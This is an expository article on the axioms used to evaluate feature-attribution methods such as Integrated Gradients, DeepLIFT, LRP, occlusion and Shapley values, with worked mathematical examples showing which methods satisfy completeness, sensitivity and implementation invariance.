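# Axioms for feature attribution, and how gradient, relevance-propagation and Taylor-based methods meet them

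## What a feature attribution is, and why it is judged by axioms

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model and one input, and returns a number for each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence. The number represents how much that part contributed to the prediction, and is negative if the part counted against the prediction. Developers use these numbers to find faults in models. For example, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) examined a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the name "charles" was acting as a trigger for the yes-or-no category.

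Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, according to Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). The correct attributions are usually unknown, so researchers can't check the methods against them. Instead, they use axioms, which are general properties that one can prove or disprove for a method without running it on data. For example, one axiom requires the attributions to add up to the prediction.

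### Models, baselines and attributions

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes $n$ numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, called features, and returns one number $f(x)$, the prediction. For a classifier, which produces a score for every class, $f$ is the score of the class being studied.

Most methods compare the input with a baseline $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$, a reference input that stands for the absence of every feature. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by arguing that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For images they use a black image as the baseline, and for text they replace the vector that represents each word with zeros. An attribution is a vector $A = (A_1, \dots, A_n)$, where $A_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the prediction at $x$, relative to $b$.

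*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple tabular example. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, using the formula $f(x_1, x_2) = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. If the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the model predicts 115,000. With a baseline of investing nothing, the natural attribution is 105,000 for the first investment and 10,000 for the second. This is hard to dispute because each feature has its own term in the formula.

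Attributions for images leave plenty of room for doubt. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The features are the pixels, the baseline is a black image, and the prediction is a severity grade. The method put the attribution on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, negative inside each lesion and positive around its edge, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. They may well be right, but we can't confirm this by checking a term in a formula.

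### ReLU, softplus and the first-order Taylor expansion

A neural network computes its output in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs (activations) of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and is undefined at zero, where the graph has a corner.

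The corner gets in the way of Taylor expansions, on which much of the theory of attribution rests. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a function near a point $a$ by its tangent line there:

$$f(x) \approx f(a) + f'(a)\,(x - a).$$

The first-order Taylor expansion of ReLU around $a = 2$ is the line $x$. This is exact for every positive $x$ but wrong for every negative $x$. At $x = -1$, for example, it gives $-1$ instead of 0. Higher-order terms do not help, because all the higher derivatives of ReLU at 2 are zero and so contain no information about the corner at 0.

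Softplus, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, is a smooth function that stays close to ReLU. At $x = 5$ it equals 5.007 and at $x = -5$ it equals 0.007. The largest gap is at zero, where softplus is 0.693. Its slope at zero is 0.5, so the first-order expansion around zero is $0.693 + 0.5x$. For $x = 0.2$ this gives 0.793 against a true value of 0.798, and for $x = 1$ it gives 1.193 against 1.313. The error grows with the distance from the expansion point, but here further terms reduce it. The second-order term, $x^2/8$, brings the estimate at $x = 1$ to 1.318. When a theory needs Taylor expansions and the network uses ReLU, the usual solution is to analyse the same network with softplus in place of ReLU, as Deng, Zou and colleagues do in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023). The results offer insight into the ReLU network but are not strictly theorems about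 it.

### The recurring methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$A_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

the rate at which the prediction changes when feature $i$ moves slightly and the others stay put. In the investment example the gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, which is useful for deciding where the next dollar should go. It is a poor account of where the 115,000 came from. For that, one can use gradient × input,

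$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

the same slope multiplied by the feature's value, which yields 105,000 and 10,000 and so reverses the ranking. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second global, and argue that people who want an explanation usually want the global kind.

On a linear model with a zero baseline, gradient × input and the other global methods in the comparison all agree. They can disagree on a product, such as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. At the input $(3, 2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the prediction is 6, the gradient is $(2, 3)$, and gradient × input is $(6, 6)$.

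Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, is

$$A_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha (x - b)\bigr)\, d\alpha .$$

The attribution to feature $i$ is the average slope with respect to that feature along the straight line from baseline to input, multiplied by the change in the feature. For the product, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $2\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. Its average is 1, and multiplying by 3 gives an attribution of 3. The second feature also gets 3. For a real network, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of it.

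Occlusion needs no derivatives. It is the drop in the prediction when the baseline value replaces feature $i$ alone:

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } b_i).$$

Setting either factor of the product to zero wipes out the whole prediction, so each feature gets 6.

The Shapley value repeats that kind of comparison in many settings. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their input values one at a time in some order, and note how much the prediction changes at the moment feature $i$ is switched; its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. With $N$ for the set of all features, and $v(S)$ for the prediction when the features in the set $S$ have their input values and the rest their baseline values, the formula is

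$$A_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. In the product, whichever feature comes first adds 0 and the second adds 6, so each gets 3 on average over the two orders. The sum has a term for every subset of the other features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

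Other versions of the Shapley value model a missing feature differently. Some average over the data, whereas the formula above uses a single baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that these choices can lead to very different results. It calls the single-baseline version Baseline Shapley, and from here on "Shapley value" refers to that version.

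The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of formula. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, Sarpong and Commey compute Integrated Gradients attributions of $(1/2, 1/2)$ from the baseline $(0, 0)$ but $(0, 1)$ from the baseline $(1, 0)$. Both results are correct, and the first feature gets zero attribution in the second case because its value is the same at the baseline and the input.

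Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works differently. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output score, which they call the relevance of the output neuron, and pass it back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. The basic rule, which later work such as *EVO-LRP* (2025) labels LRP-0, is

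$$R_j = \sum_k R_k \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}} .$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $R_k$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ has already received. The sum in the denominator runs over all the inputs $i$ of neuron $k$. The rule splits each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to weight times activation. Suppose a neuron with relevance 10 has two inputs, which contribute $6$ and $-1$ to its sum of 5. The first input receives $\tfrac{6}{5} \times 10 = 12$ and the second $-\tfrac{1}{5} \times 10 = -2$. The shares still add up to 10, although the first is larger than 10. The rule is undefined when the contributions sum to zero, which is one reason why LRP has several variants.

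Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value depend only on the function $f$, while the LRP rule also depends on the weights and activations inside the network.

### The case for axioms over tests

Suppose an attribution map for a picture of a butterfly highlights the leaf on which the butterfly sits. The method may be at fault, or the network may really rely on leaves. Sundararajan and colleagues based their 2017 argument on this ambiguity, after looking at the tests then in use.

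Wojciech Samek and colleagues proposed one of these tests in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). It randomly varies the intensities of the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score falls. A good attribution should produce a large fall. However, the score may fall only because the altered photograph looks unlike anything in the training data. (Sundararajan and colleagues are less worried about this in linear and logistic models, which are too simple for a missing feature to cause strange interactions.) Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box drawn by hand around the object. This test assumes that the network relies on the object and not on its surroundings, which is in doubt in the butterfly example.

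They concluded that no test they could think of separated the effects of unnatural test inputs, flaws in the model and flaws in the attribution method. This does not prove that no better test exists. Ancona and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they removed pixels from images of handwritten digits in order of attribution and measured the change in the output. For roughly the first 20 pixels, the order from occlusion changed the output faster. After that, the order from Integrated Gradients did, so which method did better depended on how many pixels were removed. They add that judging the maps by eye does not solve the problem, because people favour explanations that match their own expectations over ones that match the network.

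Better tests have appeared since. Sarpong and Commey describe one by Hooker and colleagues, who remove the top-ranked features and retrain the model, so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. Adebayo and colleagues replace a network's weights with random ones and check that the attributions change. Bastings and colleagues plant a known shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the attributions identify it. This last test has a known right answer, which weakens the 2017 argument somewhat. But it works only for models prepared for the purpose, and the retraining in Hooker and colleagues' test produces a new model, whose behaviour is indirect evidence about the old one. For an ordinary model already in use, the three sources of trouble remain hard to separate.

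An axiom avoids the difficulty because it concerns the method alone. If a proof shows that a method can give a non-zero attribution to a feature the function ignores, the fault lies in the method, not in the network or the test image. A proof can exclude only the faults that the chosen axioms describe, so Sundararajan and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method.

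### Where the axioms come from

Most of the axioms are older than deep learning. Economists had long studied how to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. Sundararajan and Najmi show how this problem maps onto feature attribution, with the cost function corresponding to the model, the participants to the features, and their shares of the cost to the attributions. Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 for games in which each player either takes part or doesn't. Robert Aumann and Shapley addressed continuous quantities in 1974, and their cost-sharing method is the same as Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

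The reasons for the axioms are easiest to see when the thing being divided is money. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) lists four axioms for the Shapley value: balance, zero element, symmetry and additivity. Balance requires the participants' payments to add up to the whole cost, and zero element requires that someone who never adds to the cost pays nothing. *Explaining Risks* (2025) applies Baseline Shapley to financial models and adds axioms about monotonicity.

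Two neural networks can compute the same function with different weights and wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore stated implementation invariance explicitly and made it one of their two fundamental axioms, alongside sensitivity. Economists did not need to name this axiom, because a cost function is just a function. The full list of axioms follows, with the names used in other papers.

| Axiom | Statement | Other names |
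|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(b)$. | Efficiency, balance, summation-to-delta |
| Conservation | In relevance propagation, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and equals the output. | |
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. | Sensitivity(a) |
| Dummy | A feature on which the function does not depend gets zero. | Sensitivity(b), zero element, null player |
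| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. | |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. | Additivity (for plain sums) |
| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the function, with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal attributions. | Symmetry-preserving |
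| Affine scale invariance | A change in a feature's units or zero point, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions unchanged. | |
| Demand monotonicity | If the function never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value never lowers its attribution. | |
| Proportionality | If the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to feature values. | |

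## Completeness: attributions that add up

Completeness requires the attributions to account for the whole change in the prediction between the baseline and the input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i = f(x) - f(b).$$

Sarpong and Commey call completeness the closest thing the field has to a universal target. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain that it is appealing because it gives meaning to the size and sign of each attribution. The size is how much the feature contributed to the change in the output, and the sign shows whether it pushed the output up or down. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when people use the model's score itself, such as an estimated insurance premium, and less when they only want the top class.

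Some methods average over many baselines. In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) draw baselines at random from the data. The attributions then add up to the output minus the mean output over the baselines.

### Completeness and conservation

The counterpart of completeness in layer-wise relevance propagation is conservation, which holds layer by layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i .$$

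Completeness requires the attributions to sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, while conservation requires them to sum to $f(x)$. For $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 5$ at $(3, 1)$, the output is 12, and the output at a zero baseline is 5. A complete method therefore distributes 7, naturally split into 6 and 1. A conserving method distributes all 12, so it must also allocate the constant 5. One option that Bach and colleagues give is to divide the constant equally, which results in attributions of 8.5 and 3.5.

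Completeness and conservation coincide when $f(b) = 0$. Sarpong and Commey list completeness as a consequence of conservation, which is true only under that condition. The condition often holds roughly in practice, because Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to pick a baseline with a score near zero. They add that a low score isn't enough. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but the altered photograph would be a poor baseline for elephants because the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

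LRP does not always achieve conservation. If neuron $k$ has a bias $c_k$, Bach and colleagues include it in the denominator of the basic rule. With $z_k$ for the neuron's whole sum, bias included, its inputs together receive

$$R_k\left(1 - \frac{c_k}{z_k}\right).$$

Suppose a neuron with relevance 10 has contributions of 6 and $-1$ from its inputs and a bias of 5. These sum to 10, so the inputs receive relevance of 6 and $-1$, and the bias absorbs the other 5. Bach and colleagues note that the bias's share can be redistributed to the inputs. They also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, and this constant absorbs some relevance too.

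### Why Integrated Gradients is complete

The proof takes a few lines. Let $g(\alpha) = f(b + \alpha(x - b))$ be the prediction at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from baseline to input. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr).$$

We now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(b)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the term for feature $i$ on the right becomes its Integrated Gradients attribution. The same argument works for any smooth path from $b$ to $x$, so completeness is not a reason to prefer the straight line.

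If the line crosses the corners of a ReLU network only at isolated points, they do not affect the integral. But if the line runs along a corner, Integrated Gradients can be undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, where the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line. Replacing ReLU with softplus solves the problem in this example. Since $\max(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and softplus has slope 0.5 at zero, each feature gets an attribution of 0.5.

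### Saturation and sensitivity

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one feature and one ReLU to show how gradients can fail:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat, or saturates. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so gradient × input is $2 \times 0 = 0$, even though the only feature has raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline averages the slope along the line from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

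Replacing the integral with a sum over 5 equal steps, with the slope taken at the end of each, gives 0.8; using 25 steps gives 0.96. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap of such a sum is exactly its numerical integration error. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the total with $f(x) - f(b)$, and using more steps if the two differ too much. Their usual 20 to 300 steps were not enough for a translation network, so they used 100 to 1,000. Expressing the gap as a percentage of the output difference is misleading when the output barely changes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the gap relative to the output difference on synthetic data, but as an absolute value on two biological datasets, where near-zero differences are more common.

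Individual attributions can be wrong even when the check passes, because their errors can cancel. For example, let $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_3$, with input $(1, 1, 1)$ and a zero baseline. The exact attributions are $(1, -1, 1)$. A single step, using the gradient at the input, gives $(2, -2, 1)$. Both sum to 1, so the single-step result passes the check even though its first two attributions are double their exact values.

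Gradient × input violates sensitivity in the saturation example because the only feature that changed gets zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that completeness implies sensitivity because, if only one feature has changed, its attribution must equal the whole change in the output. The argument must also assume that unchanged features get zero attribution, since completeness fixes only the total. Sarpong and Commey list this assumption as a separate axiom, missingness. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because the factor $x_i - b_i$ is zero for an unchanged feature. The Shapley value also satisfies it, because switching a feature to the value it already has doesn't change the output.

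### Occlusion counts shared effects twice

Sensitivity does not imply completeness, and occlusion is a counterexample. When only one feature differs from the baseline, occlusion gives it exactly the change in output. But for $x_1 x_2$ at $(3, 2)$, it gives each feature 6, so the attributions add up to 12 while the output is 6. For $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$ at the same input, the output is $3 + 2 + 6 = 11$. Removing the first feature lowers the output by $3 + 6 = 9$, and removing the second lowers it by $2 + 6 = 8$. These attributions add up to 17, which exceeds the output by 6 because the product term is counted twice.

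Occlusion attributions can also sum to less than the output. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both features get zero attribution.

Ancona and colleagues define a family of conditions, called Sensitivity-n, that covers both single removals and the total. For any $n$ features, the attributions must add up to the change in output when those $n$ are removed together. Occlusion satisfies the condition for single features, and completeness is the condition for all features at once. For the product at $(3, 2)$, the single-feature condition requires attributions of $(6, 6)$ and completeness requires a total of 6, so no attribution can satisfy both. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare satisfy every condition only when the model behaves linearly.

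### What biases do to the sum

The saturation example contains two biases, the 1 outside the ReLU and the 1 inside it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give an exact formula for what such constants contribute. For a ReLU network with biases $c_j$,

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j c_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}.$$

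The first sum is the total of gradient × input, and the second is the part it leaves out. At $x = 0$ the outer bias contributes 1 and the inner one $-1$, so they cancel. At $x = 2$ the ReLU is off, so the inner bias contributes nothing and the outer bias accounts for the entire output of 1. The feature raised the output from 0 to 1 by turning off the ReLU, but the change appears in the bias terms, so gradient × input gives the feature no credit for it. This can't happen in a purely linear model, because the bias is the same at the input and the baseline and drops out of the difference.

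Biases are a large part of what ordinary networks compute. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, cites a model that correctly classified more than 30 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, using only its bias term. That term varies with the image because the image determines which ReLUs are on. Srinivas and Fleuret add that batch normalisation, a common rescaling step between layers, introduces implicit biases that are often much larger than the explicit ones.

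They also prove that completeness conflicts with another property one might want. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, and the gradient is constant throughout a region. They call this weak dependence on the input. Within one region the function has $n$ slopes and a constant, which makes $n + 1$ numbers, while an attribution has $n$. Different functions must therefore share an attribution, and the output can't be recovered for all of them. (Their version of completeness asks only that one can recover the output from the attribution and the input.)

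Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that has slopes $(1, 3)$ where both features are at most 1, and $(3, 1)$ where both are above 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$, so the ranking flips even though both inputs are in the same region. They find this counter-intuitive. It seems reasonable for a method that explains the whole change from the baseline, since the second feature did matter more near the baseline. The gradient is better suited to showing what matters near the input.

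*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which deals with biases by passing back differences from the baseline instead of gradients. In the saturation example, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to $-1$ and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of these changes is 0.5, so the feature gets $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, as it should. DeepLIFT is designed to satisfy completeness, but Ancona and colleagues show that its original rule violates it when a network multiplies neurons together, as many recurrent networks do. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(3, 2)$ with a zero baseline, the output is 4, but each feature gets 4, for a total of 8.

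### Networks without biases

Removing the biases from a ReLU network makes gradient × input complete. If one multiplies the input by some $\alpha \ge 0$, every neuron's sum grows by the same factor, and so does every activation, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The output therefore satisfies

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x).$$

Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives $\sum_i x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i = f(x)$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives $f(0) = 0$. The gradient × input attributions therefore sum to $f(x) - f(0)$, and completeness and conservation are equivalent for a zero baseline.

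*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves a stronger result: when the same equation holds, gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients feature by feature, with zero as the baseline. Differentiating the equation with respect to $x_i$ shows that the slope at $\alpha x$ equals the slope at $x$ for every positive $\alpha$, so the average slope along the line from zero is the slope at the input. The theorem also covers functions with $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$, for which Integrated Gradients is gradient × input divided by $k$. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ has $k = 2$, so its gradient × input of $(6, 6)$ is twice its Integrated Gradients attribution of $(3, 3)$.

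To measure how removing biases affects accuracy, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right category is among the network's five highest-scoring categories. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

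| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell by 0.19 to 1.44 percentage points. The small differences that remain without biases come from the numerical approximation of Integrated Gradients, which needed about 128 gradient evaluations, compared with one for gradient × input. Hesse and colleagues suspect that a network trained without biases learns to compensate for them. This would fit the CIFAR-100 result, which concerns a network with biases. A later benchmark, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), found that removing batch normalisation and biases improved the measured correctness of almost all the attribution methods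 it tested.

The approach has limits, most of which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. A bias-free network must output zero for a zero input, which may not suit the task. The baseline is fixed at zero, so features with values near zero tend to get low attributions even when they matter. The other layers must also scale with their input as ReLU does. Max pooling and average pooling do, but the attention and normalisation layers of Transformers, which most language models use, do not. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) rewrites gradient × input as a form of LRP to find the layers where conservation fails and derive better rules for them.

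### How little completeness demands

A method that gives the first feature the whole difference $f(x) - f(b)$ and every other feature zero satisfies completeness for every model and input. But it violates sensitivity, because the second feature gets zero even when changing it alone changes the output. This is why deriving sensitivity from completeness requires the assumption that unchanged features get zero attribution.

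Conservation is just as permissive. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. For $f = x_1 - x_2$ at $(5, 2)$, the output is 3, and the rule assigns about 2.14 to $x_1$ and 0.86 to $x_2$. The scores add up to the output, but $x_2$ gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

Large scores of opposite sign can also cancel, since adding 1,000 to one attribution and subtracting 1,000 from another leaves the total unchanged. Sometimes the cancellation is real. For $100x_1 - 99x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the attributions 100 and $-99$ are correct. In a deep network it is harder to tell whether the cancellation is real. Lelièvre and Chen trained a network to predict the contrast of a picture from brain scans of people looking at it. The scores they computed add up to 0.56, the correlation between predicted and true contrast.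 The first visual area of the brain, V1, had strongly positive scores, and the next three, V2 to V4, had negative ones. Lelièvre and Chen suggest that V2 and V3 act as counterweights when V1 leads the network to overestimate. This is plausible, but completeness is no evidence for it, since much smaller positive and negative scores could also add up to 0.56.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which limits such cancellation. If the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no attribution may be negative. Together with completeness, this confines every attribution for such a function to the range from zero to $f(x) - f(b)$. The method that attributes the whole difference to the first feature still satisfies both axioms, but it violates the dummy axiom because it credits $x_1$ when $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$,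 which does not depend on $x_1$.

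## Implementation invariance: the same function, the same attribution

Completeness constrains the attributions for one network at a time, whereas implementation invariance compares the attributions for two. Networks $F$ and $G$ are functionally equivalent if $F(x) = G(x)$ for every input $x$, and in that case the axiom requires

$$A_i(x; F) = A_i(x; G) \quad \text{for every feature } i \text{ and every input } x.$$

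*Causal Integrated Gradients* points out that the two models being compared must share the same explanation setup, including the baseline, so attributions that change because the baseline has changed do not violate the axiom.

Occlusion and the Shapley value depend only on the function, so they satisfy the axiom. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) defines attribution methods as operations on functions, and so treats the axiom as a given. The axiom restricts only methods that use the network's internal structure.

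Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, reported that DeepLIFT, LRP and guided backpropagation all violate implementation invariance. A one-feature example shows this for guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient back through the network but discards any negative signal that reaches a ReLU. The functions $-x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ are equal everywhere. At $x = 1$, guided backpropagation gives $-1$ for the first, which contains no ReLU. It gives 0 for the second, because one ReLU is off and the other receives a signal of $-1$, which the method discards.

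### One function, two networks

DeepLIFT and LRP need an example with two features. Sundararajan and colleagues used this pair in 2017:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

Both networks have one hidden neuron for each feature and an output neuron that subtracts the second hidden activation from the first. The only difference is that the bias of $-1$ is on the output neuron in $f$ and on the first hidden neuron in $g$.

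To prove that $f$ and $g$ are equivalent, suppose first that $x_1 \ge 1$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$, so the output neurons receive the same sum. Now suppose that $x_1 < 1$. In $f$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ is negative, and subtracting $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ cannot raise it, so the output is 0. In $g$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ is 0, so the sum is at most 0 and the output is also 0.

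The examples below use the input $(3, 1)$, where both networks output 1, and the baseline $(0, 0)$, where both output 0.

### Why gradients are invariant

The derivative of a function is a limit of ratios of output changes to input changes, so it depends only on the function's outputs. Software computes it by multiplying and adding the slopes of the network's parts. By the chain rule, this gives the derivative of the whole function, whatever the parts are. At $(3, 1)$, every ReLU in both networks is on, and both gradients are $(1, -1)$.

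Integrated Gradients averages gradients, so it is invariant too. On the line from the baseline to the input, the features are $(3\alpha, \alpha)$ and both networks output $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. The gradient is $(0, 0)$ on the first half of the line and $(1, -1)$ on the second, so its average is $(0.5, -0.5)$. Multiplying by the feature changes of 3 and 1 gives attributions of $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both networks. *Causal Integrated Gradients* proves, for a related path method, that a sum over finitely many points is also invariant if both networks use the same points.

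A small exception arises in practice because software usually sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, which can make the computed gradient depend on the implementation. For example, the function $x$ can also be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but at $x = 0$ the software computes a slope of 0 for the second form. Inputs rarely put a ReLU exactly at zero, so this seldom matters.

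### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

The saturation example already applied DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to a single ReLU. To state the rule in general, write $\Delta$ for the change in a quantity between the baseline and the input. If a ReLU or another one-input non-linearity turns $z$ into $y$, the Rescale rule assigns it the multiplier

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}.$$

For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each path through the network and adds the products over all paths, as backpropagation does with slopes. A feature's attribution is this total times the feature's change. If $\Delta z$ is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary slope instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

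Besides handling saturation, the Rescale rule removes a jump in gradient × input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of $-10$. As $x$ passes 10, the output rises gradually from 0, but gradient × input jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10. The Rescale attribution with a zero baseline equals the output, so it also rises gradually.

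On $f$, both hidden neurons have a multiplier of 1. The sum in the output neuron goes from $-1$ to 1 while its activation goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The attributions are

$$3 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 \times (-1) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.5,$$

the same as for Integrated Gradients. On $g$, the sum in the first hidden neuron goes from $-1$ to 2 and its activation from 0 to 2, for a multiplier of $\tfrac{2}{3}$. The sum and the activation of the output neuron both go from 0 to 1, for a multiplier of 1. The attributions are now

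$$3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 2 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 \times (-1) \times 1 = -1.$$

Both pairs add up to 1, so DeepLIFT is complete on each network, but it divides the same output differently.

Ancona and colleagues describe each multiplier as the average slope of one non-linearity, and note that the chain rule does not hold in general for average slopes. It fails at the output neuron of $g$. As the features grow along the straight line, the sum in this neuron first falls from 0 to $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, because $x_2$ already lowers it while $x_1$ is still below 1. The sum then rises to 1, passing zero at the midpoint. The ReLU is therefore off for half of the line, and its slope averages $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The Rescale rule compares only the endpoints, 0 and 1, and gives a multiplier of 1. In $f$ the sum rises steadily from $-1$ to 1, so comparing the endpoints gives the right average.

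This failure requires at least two features. With only one, completeness forces the attribution to be $f(x) - f(b)$, which is the same for any two equivalent networks.

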